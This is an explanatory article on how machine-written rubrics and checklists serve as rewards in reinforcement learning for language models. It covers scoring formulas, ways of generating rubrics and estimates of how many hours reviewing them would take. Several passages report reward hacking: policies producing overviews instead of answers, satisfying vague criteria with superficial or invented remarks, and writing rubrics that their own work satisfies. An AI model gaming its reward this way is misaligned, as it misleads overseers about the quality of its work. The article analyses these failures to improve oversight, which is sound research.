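# Reviewing machine-written rubrics and checklists used as rewards in reinforcement learning

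## What a per-prompt rubric is and how it becomes a reward

A per-prompt rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading responses to one particular prompt. A language model acting as judge checks each response against the list. The training code turns the verdicts into a number, the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model being trained so that its later responses receive higher rewards. Another language model usually writes the rubrics, one for each training prompt, so a single training run can depend on many thousands of them.

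A language model first learns to continue text from a very large amount of writing. Developers then teach it to answer questions and follow instructions in a stage called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a *prompt* and writes a *response*. The response receives a *reward*, a number meant to reflect how good it was. Training then updates the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*.

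Terms for rubrics and their parts vary between papers. One checkable item in a rubric is a *criterion*, although some papers call each item a rubric. Some also call the judge a verifier. A *checklist* is a rubric made of yes/no questions. The *rubric generator* is the model and instructions used to write the rubrics. Developers sometimes show the model a *reference answer*, a trusted answer to the prompt, while it writes.

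### How a score changes the policy

The most common algorithm for this kind of training is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tabulate 19 methods, and nine of them use GRPO or an extension of it. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt: eight in *MatrixReward* (2026), a typical recent experiment, and 16 in the experiments of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Each response $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares that reward with the rest of the group:

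$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards (a measure of how spread out they are), and $A_i$ is the *advantage* of response $i$. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also limits how far one step can move the policy and penalizes drift away from a saved reference copy of the model. Lambert (2026) stresses in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with the others from the same prompt. A reward of 0.6 therefore gives a positive advantage only when the group's average reward is below 0.6.

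Some checklist methods use direct preference optimization (DPO) instead. DPO trains on pairs of responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference copy. A rubric can determine which response is marked as chosen. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled two responses to each prompt, scored both against that prompt's checklist and marked the higher scorer as chosen. They kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one criterion, because two nearly equal responses carry little information. Standard DPO gives all the remaining pairs the same weight, regardless of how far apart their scores are.

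Neither algorithm includes the rubric in the policy's input. The rubric affects training only through the score, so anything the score leaves out has no direct influence on what the policy learns.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest reward is an exact answer check. Lambert's example is a prompt asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests instead. The Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it used such rules wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate.

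Most requests people make to a chatbot have no such answer. Lambert contrasts the prime-number question with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. For creative writing, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a learned reward model, which is a model trained to score responses. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models trained on human preferences tend to pick up on surface features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. People also can't read the basis for a score, because it is encoded in the model's parameters.

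Written principles are one way to avoid that. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model then compares two responses using a principle drawn at random from the list. Lambert gives the example of whether an answer encourages violence. The same list applies to every prompt. This makes the system easier to check, because there is one document to read and people wrote it.

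Principles general enough for every prompt are of little help in judging the response to a particular one. "Is the answer truthful?" doesn't help a judge decide whether a response about chest pain left out a crucial warning. Viswanathan and colleagues object to fixed criteria in general because using them assumes that one set can cover everything relevant. Gunjal and colleagues tested a version of this argument by training one policy with the same generic rubric for all prompts (with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information) and others with a separate rubric for each prompt. The policy trained with the generic rubric did worse, which they attributed to the rubric missing the requirements and typical mistakes of individual prompts.

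Lambert reprints a per-prompt rubric for a request from a museum curator, who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. Some of the rubric's ten criteria make sense only for this prompt, like the requirements that the response include exactly five artifacts and that no two share a culture or a period. But about half concern clarity, style and relevance, and would fit almost any request. Writing a separate rubric for every prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that its criteria are specific to that prompt.

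Constitutions and per-prompt rubrics can also be combined. Shan and Shao treat them as the same kind of object, differing in how much they depend on the prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues combined them because, in early experiments, their policy sometimes produced a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. They suspected *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward while failing to improve, or even worsening, what the reward was supposed to measure. So they added one universal criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight. It requires the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and suit its context in tone.

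Per-prompt rubrics also give partial credit, whereas an exact check usually gives 1 or 0. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this provides a dense and stable training signal. Two mediocre responses that satisfy different numbers of criteria get different rewards, and GRPO needs such differences to learn. However, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric* that rubric rewards are interpretable but, unlike programmatic checks, not deterministically verifiable. The judge may be wrong even when a person can understand why it scored a response 0.7.

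By late 2026 the method is ordinary practice. In the 29 November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes reinforcement learning with rubrics as established, with meaningful improvements in skills such as scientific reasoning and factuality, and notes that developers generally generate a separate rubric for each prompt. *Rubricon* (2026) uses the same generated rubrics to evaluate models and to train them. Shan and Shao find rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of four commercial systems from Chinese developers, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but add that these practices are often only partly documented.

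DeepSeek's approach has changed over about 18 months. Shan and Shao note that for tasks that are hard to verify, the company now reports rubric-guided training data and a "generative reward model", meaning a language model that writes out its assessment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds that the company trains a single model both to respond and to judge, using only a minimal set of human annotations. This lowers costs, but it also means that people supply less of the judgment that goes into the reward.

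### The formula

*Focal Reward* (2026) divides the usual procedure into two parts. The judge first gives a verdict on each criterion, and a fixed rule then combines the verdicts, with either preset or equal weights. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues, the reward is the summed weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the summed weight of all criteria:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

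The prompt is $x$, the response is $y$, and the rubric has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. With positive weights, the reward lies between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between a prompt with twenty criteria and one with seven. An exact answer check is the special case of a single criterion with weight 1.

Other projects allow finer verdicts. In *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025), the judge can give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score each checklist item from 0 to 100 and took the average of 25 such scores. If a small program could also check the item (whether a text contains a given keyword, for instance), they averaged in its result.

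In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the rubric generator labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers chose the weights for these labels by hand, setting them at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They word each pitfall as something the response avoids, so a response earns credit for avoiding it. One generator prompt that Lambert reprints instead specifies negative weights of −1 or −2 for pitfalls.

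In an invented example, a user asks, "I'm 30 weeks pregnant and have had a bad headache and blurred vision since yesterday. What should I do?" These symptoms can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. A four-criterion rubric for this prompt might grade two responses as follows.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
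| Tells the user to get a medical assessment the same day | Essential | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Names pre-eclampsia as a possible cause | Important | 0.7 | met | met |
| Suggests noting when the symptoms began and how they changed | Optional | 0.3 | missed | met |
| Avoids recommending ibuprofen | Pitfall | 0.9 | met | met |
| **Reward** | | **2.9** | **2.6/2.9 = 0.90** | **1.9/2.9 = 0.66** |

The rewards correctly rank A, clearly the better response, above B, but the size of B's reward is troubling. Response B explains the condition correctly and never tells the woman to see anyone, yet it gets about two thirds of the available reward. The generator prompt that Lambert reprints defines an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response", but in a weighted sum, missing that criterion only lowers the score. In longer rubrics, the deduction is a smaller share of the total.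 With ten important criteria and one essential one, a response that misses only the essential one scores 7.0/8.0, or 0.88.

Whether this matters in training depends on the other responses in the group. If several of them tell the woman to get help, B will probably score below the average, and GRPO will make responses like it less likely. Suppose instead that the policy is still weak and all four responses in a group omit the advice. One misses nothing else and scores 0.66; the others miss further criteria and score 0.55, 0.41 and 0.31. The average is 0.48, so the first two get positive advantages (about 1.3 and 0.5) and the update reinforces them. Because all four miss the essential criterion, it has no effect on their ranking.

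### One score for the whole rubric

Alternatively, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric with its labels, and returns a single rating from 1 to 10 that replaces the weighted sum. The training code rescales this rating to between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues call this method implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

With a rubric of ten criteria and a group of 16 responses, giving each response a single rating takes 16 calls to the judge for one prompt, against 160 if the judge assesses each criterion separately. A judge giving a single rating can also consider how criteria interact, and could in principle treat response B as a failure however many minor points it earned. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall results with this version. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians,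 it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a 1-to-10 rating given without a rubric. They found fixed weighted sums more controllable but sometimes brittle.

The weighted sum is much easier for a reviewer to work with, though. The reviewer can calculate from the rubric's text alone how much each criterion counts toward the reward, as in the table above, and can trace a surprising reward to the verdict that caused it. With a single rating, the labels guide the judge but have no fixed weights. To find out how much the word "essential" affects the rating, the reviewer has to run the judge on many responses and compare the results.

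Either way, the rubric is plain text. A doctor who has never trained a model could read the four criteria above and object that the first should outweigh the rest, or that the list doesn't mention calling an ambulance if the symptoms get worse. Nobody can read a learned reward model this way, and much of the case for rubrics rests on this difference. At a small scale, people do read the criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a demonstration on 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, about 3,000 in all. The judge cost around $12 for the entire run. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write checklists for 130,000 prompts. Each of those checklists is as readable as the expert-curated ones, but someone has to read them, and it is unclear who does.

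## Choosing how the rubrics are generated

The main choice is what material to give the rubric generator. It needs at least the training prompt, but developers can also supply a reference answer, search results, a few responses of uneven quality, a pair of responses ranked by preference, or the policy's latest responses. In most published comparisons, the extra material improves the trained policy by a few points. It also affects what a reviewer can check, because a criterion drawn from a document or a failed response is much easier to judge with that source at hand.

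### Supplying a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues built two public rubric sets from reference answers, one for 20,166 medical questions and one for 20,625 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. For each rubric, the model received a question, a reference answer and an instruction to write 7 to 20 items. Most rubrics are near the minimum length, with an average of 7.5 items, and the two sets together contain about 305,000 items.

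The researchers tested what the reference answers contribute by training the same small policy with different rewards on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and evaluating it on 1,000 others. In the three versions that used rubrics, the judge gave each response a single rating based on the whole rubric.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
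| Rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues call the step from 31.7% to 32.0% significant, but the difference is only 0.3 points and they give no error bars for these scores. The 1.1-point gap between human-written and generated rubrics could easily be noise too. I would put more weight on the larger gaps. When no reference answer is available, using a rubric adds 8.1 points, and giving the generator a reference adds another 3.9.

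Rating responses directly against a reference answer works about as well as using a rubric written without a reference answer. Much of the value therefore comes from the reference answers, so anyone reviewing the rubrics also has to check who wrote those answers and whether they are right.

The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so a current generator may be able to supply much of what o3-mini needed a reference answer for. Another of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons suggests this. Without references, the policy trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2% and the one trained on o3-mini's scored 32.4%. That difference is about half of what o3-mini's rubrics gained from references. But a larger generator was not always better, since rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did slightly better than those from the 32-billion-parameter version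 (31.9% against 31.1%).

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), human-written rubrics beat o3-mini's on seven of nine measures. This is compatible with the earlier finding that generated rubrics come close to human ones, because those rubrics were generated with a reference answer and o3-mini had only the prompt. The RubricBench benchmark also shows a gap between human and generated rubrics.

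When there is no reference answer, retrieval can partly substitute for one. *RubricRAG* (2026) has the generator look up related queries. *DR Tulu*, a project that trains a model to write research reports, runs a web search on each prompt and gives the generator the results. After 500 training steps, the policy's average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with search-based rubrics, to 55.6 with rubrics written without search, and to 54.8 with one general rubric.

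Search also made the criteria more specific. A language model classified 56% of the search-based criteria as specifying what a response should contain (for example, "mention benchmarks A and B"), compared with 22% of those written without search. The rest were vaguer, such as "discuss benchmarks", which a policy can satisfy with a superficial or even invented remark. Specific criteria are harder to game in this way but slower to review, because the reviewer has to know whether A and B are the right benchmarks.

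A reference answer can also contain too little to guide the rubric generator. One example in Gunjal and colleagues' paper asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria restates it, and the generator supplied the other six. One of those six, weighted 4 out of 5, requires an explanation of how immulcifiers modify solubility. The word looks like a garbled "emulsifiers", so a policy that accepts it can earn more reward than one that questions it.

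Reviewers should also read the generator's instructions, because a single line there can affect thousands of criteria. Under the medical instructions, a pitfall describes a mistake and has a negative weight. In the printed medical example, a response accordingly loses a point if it "does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection" of a patient's blood acidity. The science example also has a weight of −1, but it requires that the answer *not* make a certain assumption. Read literally, this criterion takes a point away from a response that correctly avoids the mistake.

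In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues instead give every pitfall a weight of +0.9 in the weighted sum. That fixes the science criterion but breaks the medical one, because a response now earns credit for leaving out the risks. The two sets contain about 42,000 pitfalls, and two examples aren't enough to tell how many are worded each way. In a separate test, removing all pitfalls left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models have trouble anticipating which mistakes matter, but inconsistent wording may be another reason.

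### Starting from responses that fail

A generator can also work from flawed responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares two ways of writing a checklist. In the direct method, a model turns the user's request into yes/no questions, which may merely repeat the request. In the candidate-based method, four small Qwen2.5 models first write responses of varying quality. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model, then lists the ways responses could fail, phrases them as questions and gives each a weight from 0 to 100.

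Viswanathan and colleagues rated checklists for 50 prompts by hand and preferred the candidate-based version for 56% of them and the direct version for 38%. The biggest difference was in atomicity (whether each question covers only one thing), where candidate-based checklists scored 90% and direct ones 68%. GPT-4o, rating checklists for all 500 prompts in the same benchmark, scored both at about 99% on atomicity and reversed the human ranking on comprehensiveness. The 50 prompts came from the easier part of the benchmark, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable, but a disagreement this large suggests that a model checking rubrics can miss compound questions that people notice.

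The choice of method also affected training. The table compares both kinds of checklist with Skywork, one of the highest-ranked learned reward models at the time. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows detailed instructions, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use more general requests.

| Benchmark | Before training | Direct checklists | Candidate-based checklists | Skywork reward model |
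|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | not reported | 36.2 | 44.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | not reported | 54.6 | 55.1 |

Candidate-based checklists were the only reward to improve all five scores, although some of the gains were small and Skywork did far better on AlpacaEval. Direct checklists slightly lowered the IFEval score. On the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a scoring method picks the better of two responses, the checklists scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

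In their recipe, averaging 25 judge scores per question took 92 hours on eight H100 chips. Averaging five took 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent. DPO needed some filtering of response pairs, but when the filtering was moderate, selecting pairs by their largest gap on one question gave almost the same results as selecting them by overall score.

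The small verification programs are attractive because a reviewer can run them on test cases, but they can be wrong. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one program checked whether the response was in Spanish and gave full marks to a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese fragments. The judge gave it 0. Because the method averages the two scores, the response would still have received half marks on that question.

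To stop policies from writing overviews, Viswanathan and colleagues added the same universal requirement to all 130,000 checklists, so it is the quickest part of the set to review. It combines directness and a suitable tone in one question, which goes against their own rule of atomicity. The requirement also doesn't necessarily help other policies. When Rezaei and colleagues later added it to human-written rubrics, their policy's win rate on general prompts fell from 62.2% to 59.1%, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.4 to 53.8.

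Candidate-based checklists are also limited because they reflect the failures of the models that wrote the candidates, and a stronger policy will make different mistakes. *QUBRIC* (2026) addresses this by giving the generator one response from the policy and a better one from a teacher model. The generator is instructed to turn the teacher's advantages into critical criteria, but also to treat content in both responses as probably essential, so an error they share can become a critical requirement. A reviewer who has both responses could see where the error came from, but a reviewer who has only the finished rubric would need to know the subject to notice it.

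### Training a model to write rubrics

Calling a large commercial model for every prompt is expensive, so several projects train a smaller generator. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with prompts that come with a preferred and a rejected response. A model reads both responses and writes criteria that explain the preference. Some are "hard rules" taken from the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and others are "principles", such as keeping a consistent tone. The same model then compares the responses using the new rubric, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the model picks the preferred response. They then train an 8-billion-parameter model to write similar rubrics from the prompt alone.

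This generator and a judge trained on the same data picked the better response 70.1% of the time on average across a range of benchmarks. The untrained version of the model, writing its own rubrics and judging with them, averaged 57.7%. The benefit was smaller when the OpenRubrics system was used to train a policy, which scored 79.5 on IFEval, less than a point above the policy trained on candidate-based checklists.

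The filter can pass a useless rubric, because a judge that would have chosen the right response without the rubric will probably choose it with the rubric too. The filter also tests the rubric as a whole, so one bad criterion can survive among seven good ones. For the medical and science prompts, the preferences came from two learned reward models, not from people. If those models scored long answers higher, the generator could turn that bias into a sensible-looking criterion about thoroughness. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the underlying models and data.

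*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains its rubric generator first to imitate a teacher's rubrics and then with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 if the rubric is well formed and scores the preferred response above the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The paper notes that separating two given responses is a different goal from being faithful to the task, and it measures both. For example, if only the preferred response uses bullet points, a criterion that rewards bullet points separates the pair even if the user never wanted any.

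Other projects try to keep the benefit of reference answers without needing one for each new question. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a teacher model sees the question and a reference answer, while a student model sees only the question. The student writes a rubric, and training moves its prediction at each word toward the teacher's. The student can then write rubrics for questions that have no reference answer. These rubrics may be as specific as those written from a reference answer, but a reviewer has no reference to check them against, and a specific criterion may be the student's guess.

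Having the policy write its own rubrics is riskier still. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* does this in a repeating loop, with the aim of improving the rubrics and the policy together. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) also uses one model for both jobs, but warns that if the same task reward trained both, the model could learn to write rubrics that its own work satisfies, raising scores without improving the work. To prevent this, the project instead trains the rubric writer on whether its rubric ranks several attempts at one subtask in the same order as their verified outcomes. This safeguard is sensible, but it needs verifiable outcomes, which many of the tasks that call for rubrics don't have.

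### Combining several generators

Shan and Shao suggest thinking of a generated rubric as one sample from the many rubrics a generator could have written for the same prompt. On this view, reward hacking happens when a policy overfits to the quirks of that one sample. Combining rubrics from different models should make such quirks matter less.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of about 110,000 rubrics built partly on this idea. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, each draft a rubric from the prompt, a sample response and a list of principles for good rubrics. Another model call then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent response exceptional. For example, it might supplement "Is the code correct?" with a criterion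 about handling an edge case efficiently.

The researchers added the stages one at a time and trained a policy on the medical rubrics produced at each step. With rubrics from a single plain request to GPT-5.1, the policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the sample response and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging drafts raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The plain request accounts for most of the final score, and the later stages together added 5.3 points.

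This matters for the most striking comparison in the paper. Li and colleagues took Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, regenerated the rubrics with their own process and trained the same policy. Its HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The new rubrics came from a more elaborate process, but also from much newer models, and the ablation suggests that the newer models may explain a large part of the gain. (The prompts in the two experiments differ, so this is only a rough inference.)

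Li and colleagues also report that their best 14-billion-parameter policy beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 on HealthBench, 69.3 to 67.2. This does not show that the smaller model knows more medicine, because HealthBench grades with rubrics, and training on long medical rubrics is good preparation for it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the same policy scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

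The process also produces a lot to read. The generator's instructions limit a rubric to 25 criteria, yet the medical and writing rubrics average more than 30, perhaps because the last stage adds criteria after the merge. Those two subjects alone must contain more than 1.4 million criteria. Li and colleagues compared human and model verdicts on whether responses met 940 criteria, and judges with 30 billion or more parameters agreed well with people, but the comparison didn't test whether the criteria were worth applying.

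Faults in a public rubric set can spread to later projects that reuse it. *DR Tulu* reuses Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics for about 4,000 prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains on both Gunjal and colleagues' science set and RubricHub, after removing rubrics with fewer than 5 or more than 60 criteria. It also has a model condense rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader items. A person can read the condensed rubrics much faster, but each item leaves more to the judge's discretion.

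### Writing rubrics during training

The rubrics described so far can all be written before training begins, except those the policy writes itself. Some methods generate new rubrics as the policy changes, because a fixed rubric can't cover every fault that might appear in its responses. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response that mentions this and then adds an irrelevant fact about acidic conditions gets the same full score as one without the irrelevant fact.

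Their method compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version. For each prompt, o3-mini examines eight such pairs and writes weighted criteria for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. A second step merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria to add to the rubric for that update. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0% with the added criteria, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.4 to 56.5.

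Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a short mathematical argument. Imagine a complete list of everything that makes a response to a prompt good, and suppose that the rubric contains only part of it. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training would move the policy if it used the full list, and $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric moves it. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

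The square root depends on the policy, not the rubric. The last term, $\|w_I\|_1$, is the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong. This argument assumes that everything in the rubric belongs on the ideal list. The criteria that o3-mini adds take effect without anyone reviewing them, and if one doesn't belong on that list, the same reasoning adds its weight to the limit.

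With 3,364 training prompts, three passes through the data and about eight new criteria per prompt on each pass, the experiments would also have produced roughly 80,000 criteria, compared with about 49,000 written by people. In one published sample, a column under a question about making a chemical from glyoxal lists criteria about protecting human neurons. This is probably a layout mistake in the paper, but if the training code had mixed up the prompts, a review completed before training would not have caught it.

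*DR Tulu* combines search-based criteria that stay fixed throughout training with criteria that change. At each step, a generator reads the policy's latest responses and the current rubric, then proposes criteria for new strengths and faults. The training code deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same, and keeps a limited number of those whose scores vary most. Over a longer run, the changing criteria raised average performance by up to two points.

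In one demonstration, the policy began putting Python code into a survey article. The generator added a criterion against irrelevant code in response, after which such code became less common. However, if every response makes the same serious mistake, they all get the same score on a new criterion against it, so the deletion rule removes that criterion.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) writes criteria for each pair of answers after reading both. A reviewer can therefore inspect the instructions for writing the rubric in advance, but not the rubric itself.

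Shan and Shao found only partial documentation for the large developers' own models, so it is often unclear which of these methods applies to them. An outside reviewer would need to ask for the generator's instructions and inputs along with the rubrics.

| Method | What the generator sees | What a reviewer can inspect, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The prompt | All rubrics before training, but no source to check them against |
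| Reference answer or search | The prompt and a trusted answer or retrieved documents | All rubrics and their sources before training |
| Failed responses | The prompt and responses of varying quality | All checklists before training, and the responses if the developer kept them |
| Trained generator | Usually the prompt alone, after learning from preferences or reference answers | The generator's training data and the finished rubrics before the policy's training |
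| Several generators | The prompt, sample responses and other models' drafts | The final rubrics before training, and the drafts if the developer kept them |
| Rubrics written during training | The policy's latest responses and, usually, the existing rubric | The instructions and any starting rubrics before training; new criteria only in logs, during or after it |

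## Estimating the reviewing work

Each of the public rubric sets would take roughly 1,300 to 12,000 hours to read at a quick pace. That is too long for one person, but a company could pay a team to do it. A developer can also generate a replacement set for a few thousand dollars, and the team would then have to start again.

### From criteria to hours

Gunjal and colleagues' two sets each contain about 150,000 criteria, near the low end of the 140,000 to 400,000 that their instructions allowed. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has 160,000 model-written criteria for 21,400 research questions drawn from survey articles in 75 academic fields.

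Newer rubrics tend to be longer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, counted 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 each. They trained on 32,325 prompts with rubrics from Li and colleagues' RubricHub. If the 500 prompts are typical, the training rubrics contained about 840,000 criteria.

A reader who spends 30 seconds on each criterion has time to notice that something looks wrong, but not to look anything up. At that rate, the 840,000 criteria would take 7,000 hours. WildChecklists, the set of 130,000 checklists from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, would take about 10,800 hours at five minutes per checklist, which is more than five working years for one person.

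Both of those times are guesses. The closest measurement is in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026). Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for grading the notes that an AI system produces from recorded medical appointments. The paper reports 919 hours of work for 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. With a median of five criteria per rubric, that is about 3.5 minutes per criterion.

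Checking a finished rubric should take less time than these clinicians spent, since they also read the transcript, compared three to five notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote the criteria. They drafted 5,797 rubrics and kept just over half, because a rubric passed only if it scored the clinician's preferred note above the worst one in every combination of three scoring runs. The same hours come to about 9.5 minutes per draft, still almost twice the assumed five.

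| Rubric set | Rubrics | Criteria | Hours at the assumed pace | Hours at the clinicians' pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yifei and colleagues | 21,400 | 160,000 | 1,300 | 9,300 |
| Gunjal and colleagues, both sets | 40,800 | 305,000 | 2,500 | 17,800 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, training prompts | 32,325 | about 840,000 | 7,000 | 49,000 |
| WildChecklists | 130,000 | not counted here | 10,800 | 38,400 |
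| RubricHub, medicine and writing only | about 47,000 | over 1.4 million | 11,700 | 82,000 |

The assumed pace is 30 seconds per criterion, or five minutes per checklist for WildChecklists. The clinicians' pace is 3.5 minutes per criterion, or 17.7 minutes per checklist. A careful check probably takes somewhere between the times in the two columns. It will be nearer the right-hand column for criteria like a drug dose, which even a doctor might want to look up.

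A large developer could afford this review. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues use for clinicians' time, spending five minutes reviewing each of 130,000 checklists would cost about $1.1 million. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 legal and finance professionals to write a benchmark, and a team of that size could review all the checklists in about 60 hours per person.

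Shah and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write rubrics of four to six criteria for about two cents per rubric. At that price, 130,000 new rubrics cost about $2,600, roughly a quarter of one percent of the cost of reading them. A developer can change one line of the generator's instructions and replace the whole set the same day. Li and colleagues compared four versions of their medical rubrics in a single paper, and reading all four would have cost about four times as much as reading one.

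One reader per rubric may not be enough either. Shah and colleagues had two clinicians write separate rubrics for each case, used both to rank the same ten notes, and measured how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the median agreement was between 0.38 and 0.57, depending on the version of the system. Some of the disagreement arose because the later notes were nearly all good and therefore hard to rank. But experts evidently also differ about what belongs in a rubric, and adding a second reader doubles the reviewing hours.

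### What expert-written rubrics have cost

Benchmarks also indicate the cost, because their developers often pay experts to write or check every rubric. *DoGBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write software documentation, and some of its rubrics come from the software's maintainers. For *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) built auditing tasks around invented companies. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts and rubrics for AI systems that produce research reports.

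| Project | Reported time | What the time covers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 919 hours | Reading cases, ranking notes, writing and testing rubrics | 18 minutes per accepted rubric |
| *DoGBench* | No total | Writing a rubric | 30 to 60 minutes per rubric |
| Huang and colleagues | Just over 1,100 hours | Building and reviewing the whole benchmark of 90 tasks | 12 hours per task |
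| Sharma and colleagues | Over 2,800 hours | Building a benchmark of 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria | 28 hours per prompt |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 90, mostly because they measure different work. The twelve hours cover more than the auditing rubric, since the auditors also helped design the companies' financial records and prepared the correct answers. For *ResearchRubrics*, one expert wrote each prompt and its rubric, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third did a final independent review. This work took more than an hour per criterion in total, but Sharma and colleagues don't report the writing and reviewing times separately.

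The auditing project is the most useful comparison for machine-written rubrics. A senior auditor wrote example rubrics for the core areas of an audit, and a model used them as a pattern to write rubrics for the remaining tasks. Certified accountants then checked the rubrics against several models' submissions and revised them. The rubrics average only ten checks per task, and the reviewers knew the subject.

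For *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes/no items for each of 1,147 examples. A senior reviewer then merged the two rubrics, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Following this procedure for WildChecklists would require 260,000 drafts before any merging. Even at 9.5 minutes per draft, writing them would take about 41,000 hours.

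For *PRBench*, one professional wrote each rubric and a second reviewed and edited it. Another group of experts then marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a written reason. They agreed with 93.9% of the 19,356 criteria, which is a good result but leaves about 1,200 disputed even after this review. If the 840,000 machine-written criteria were as good, experts would dispute about 51,000 of them.

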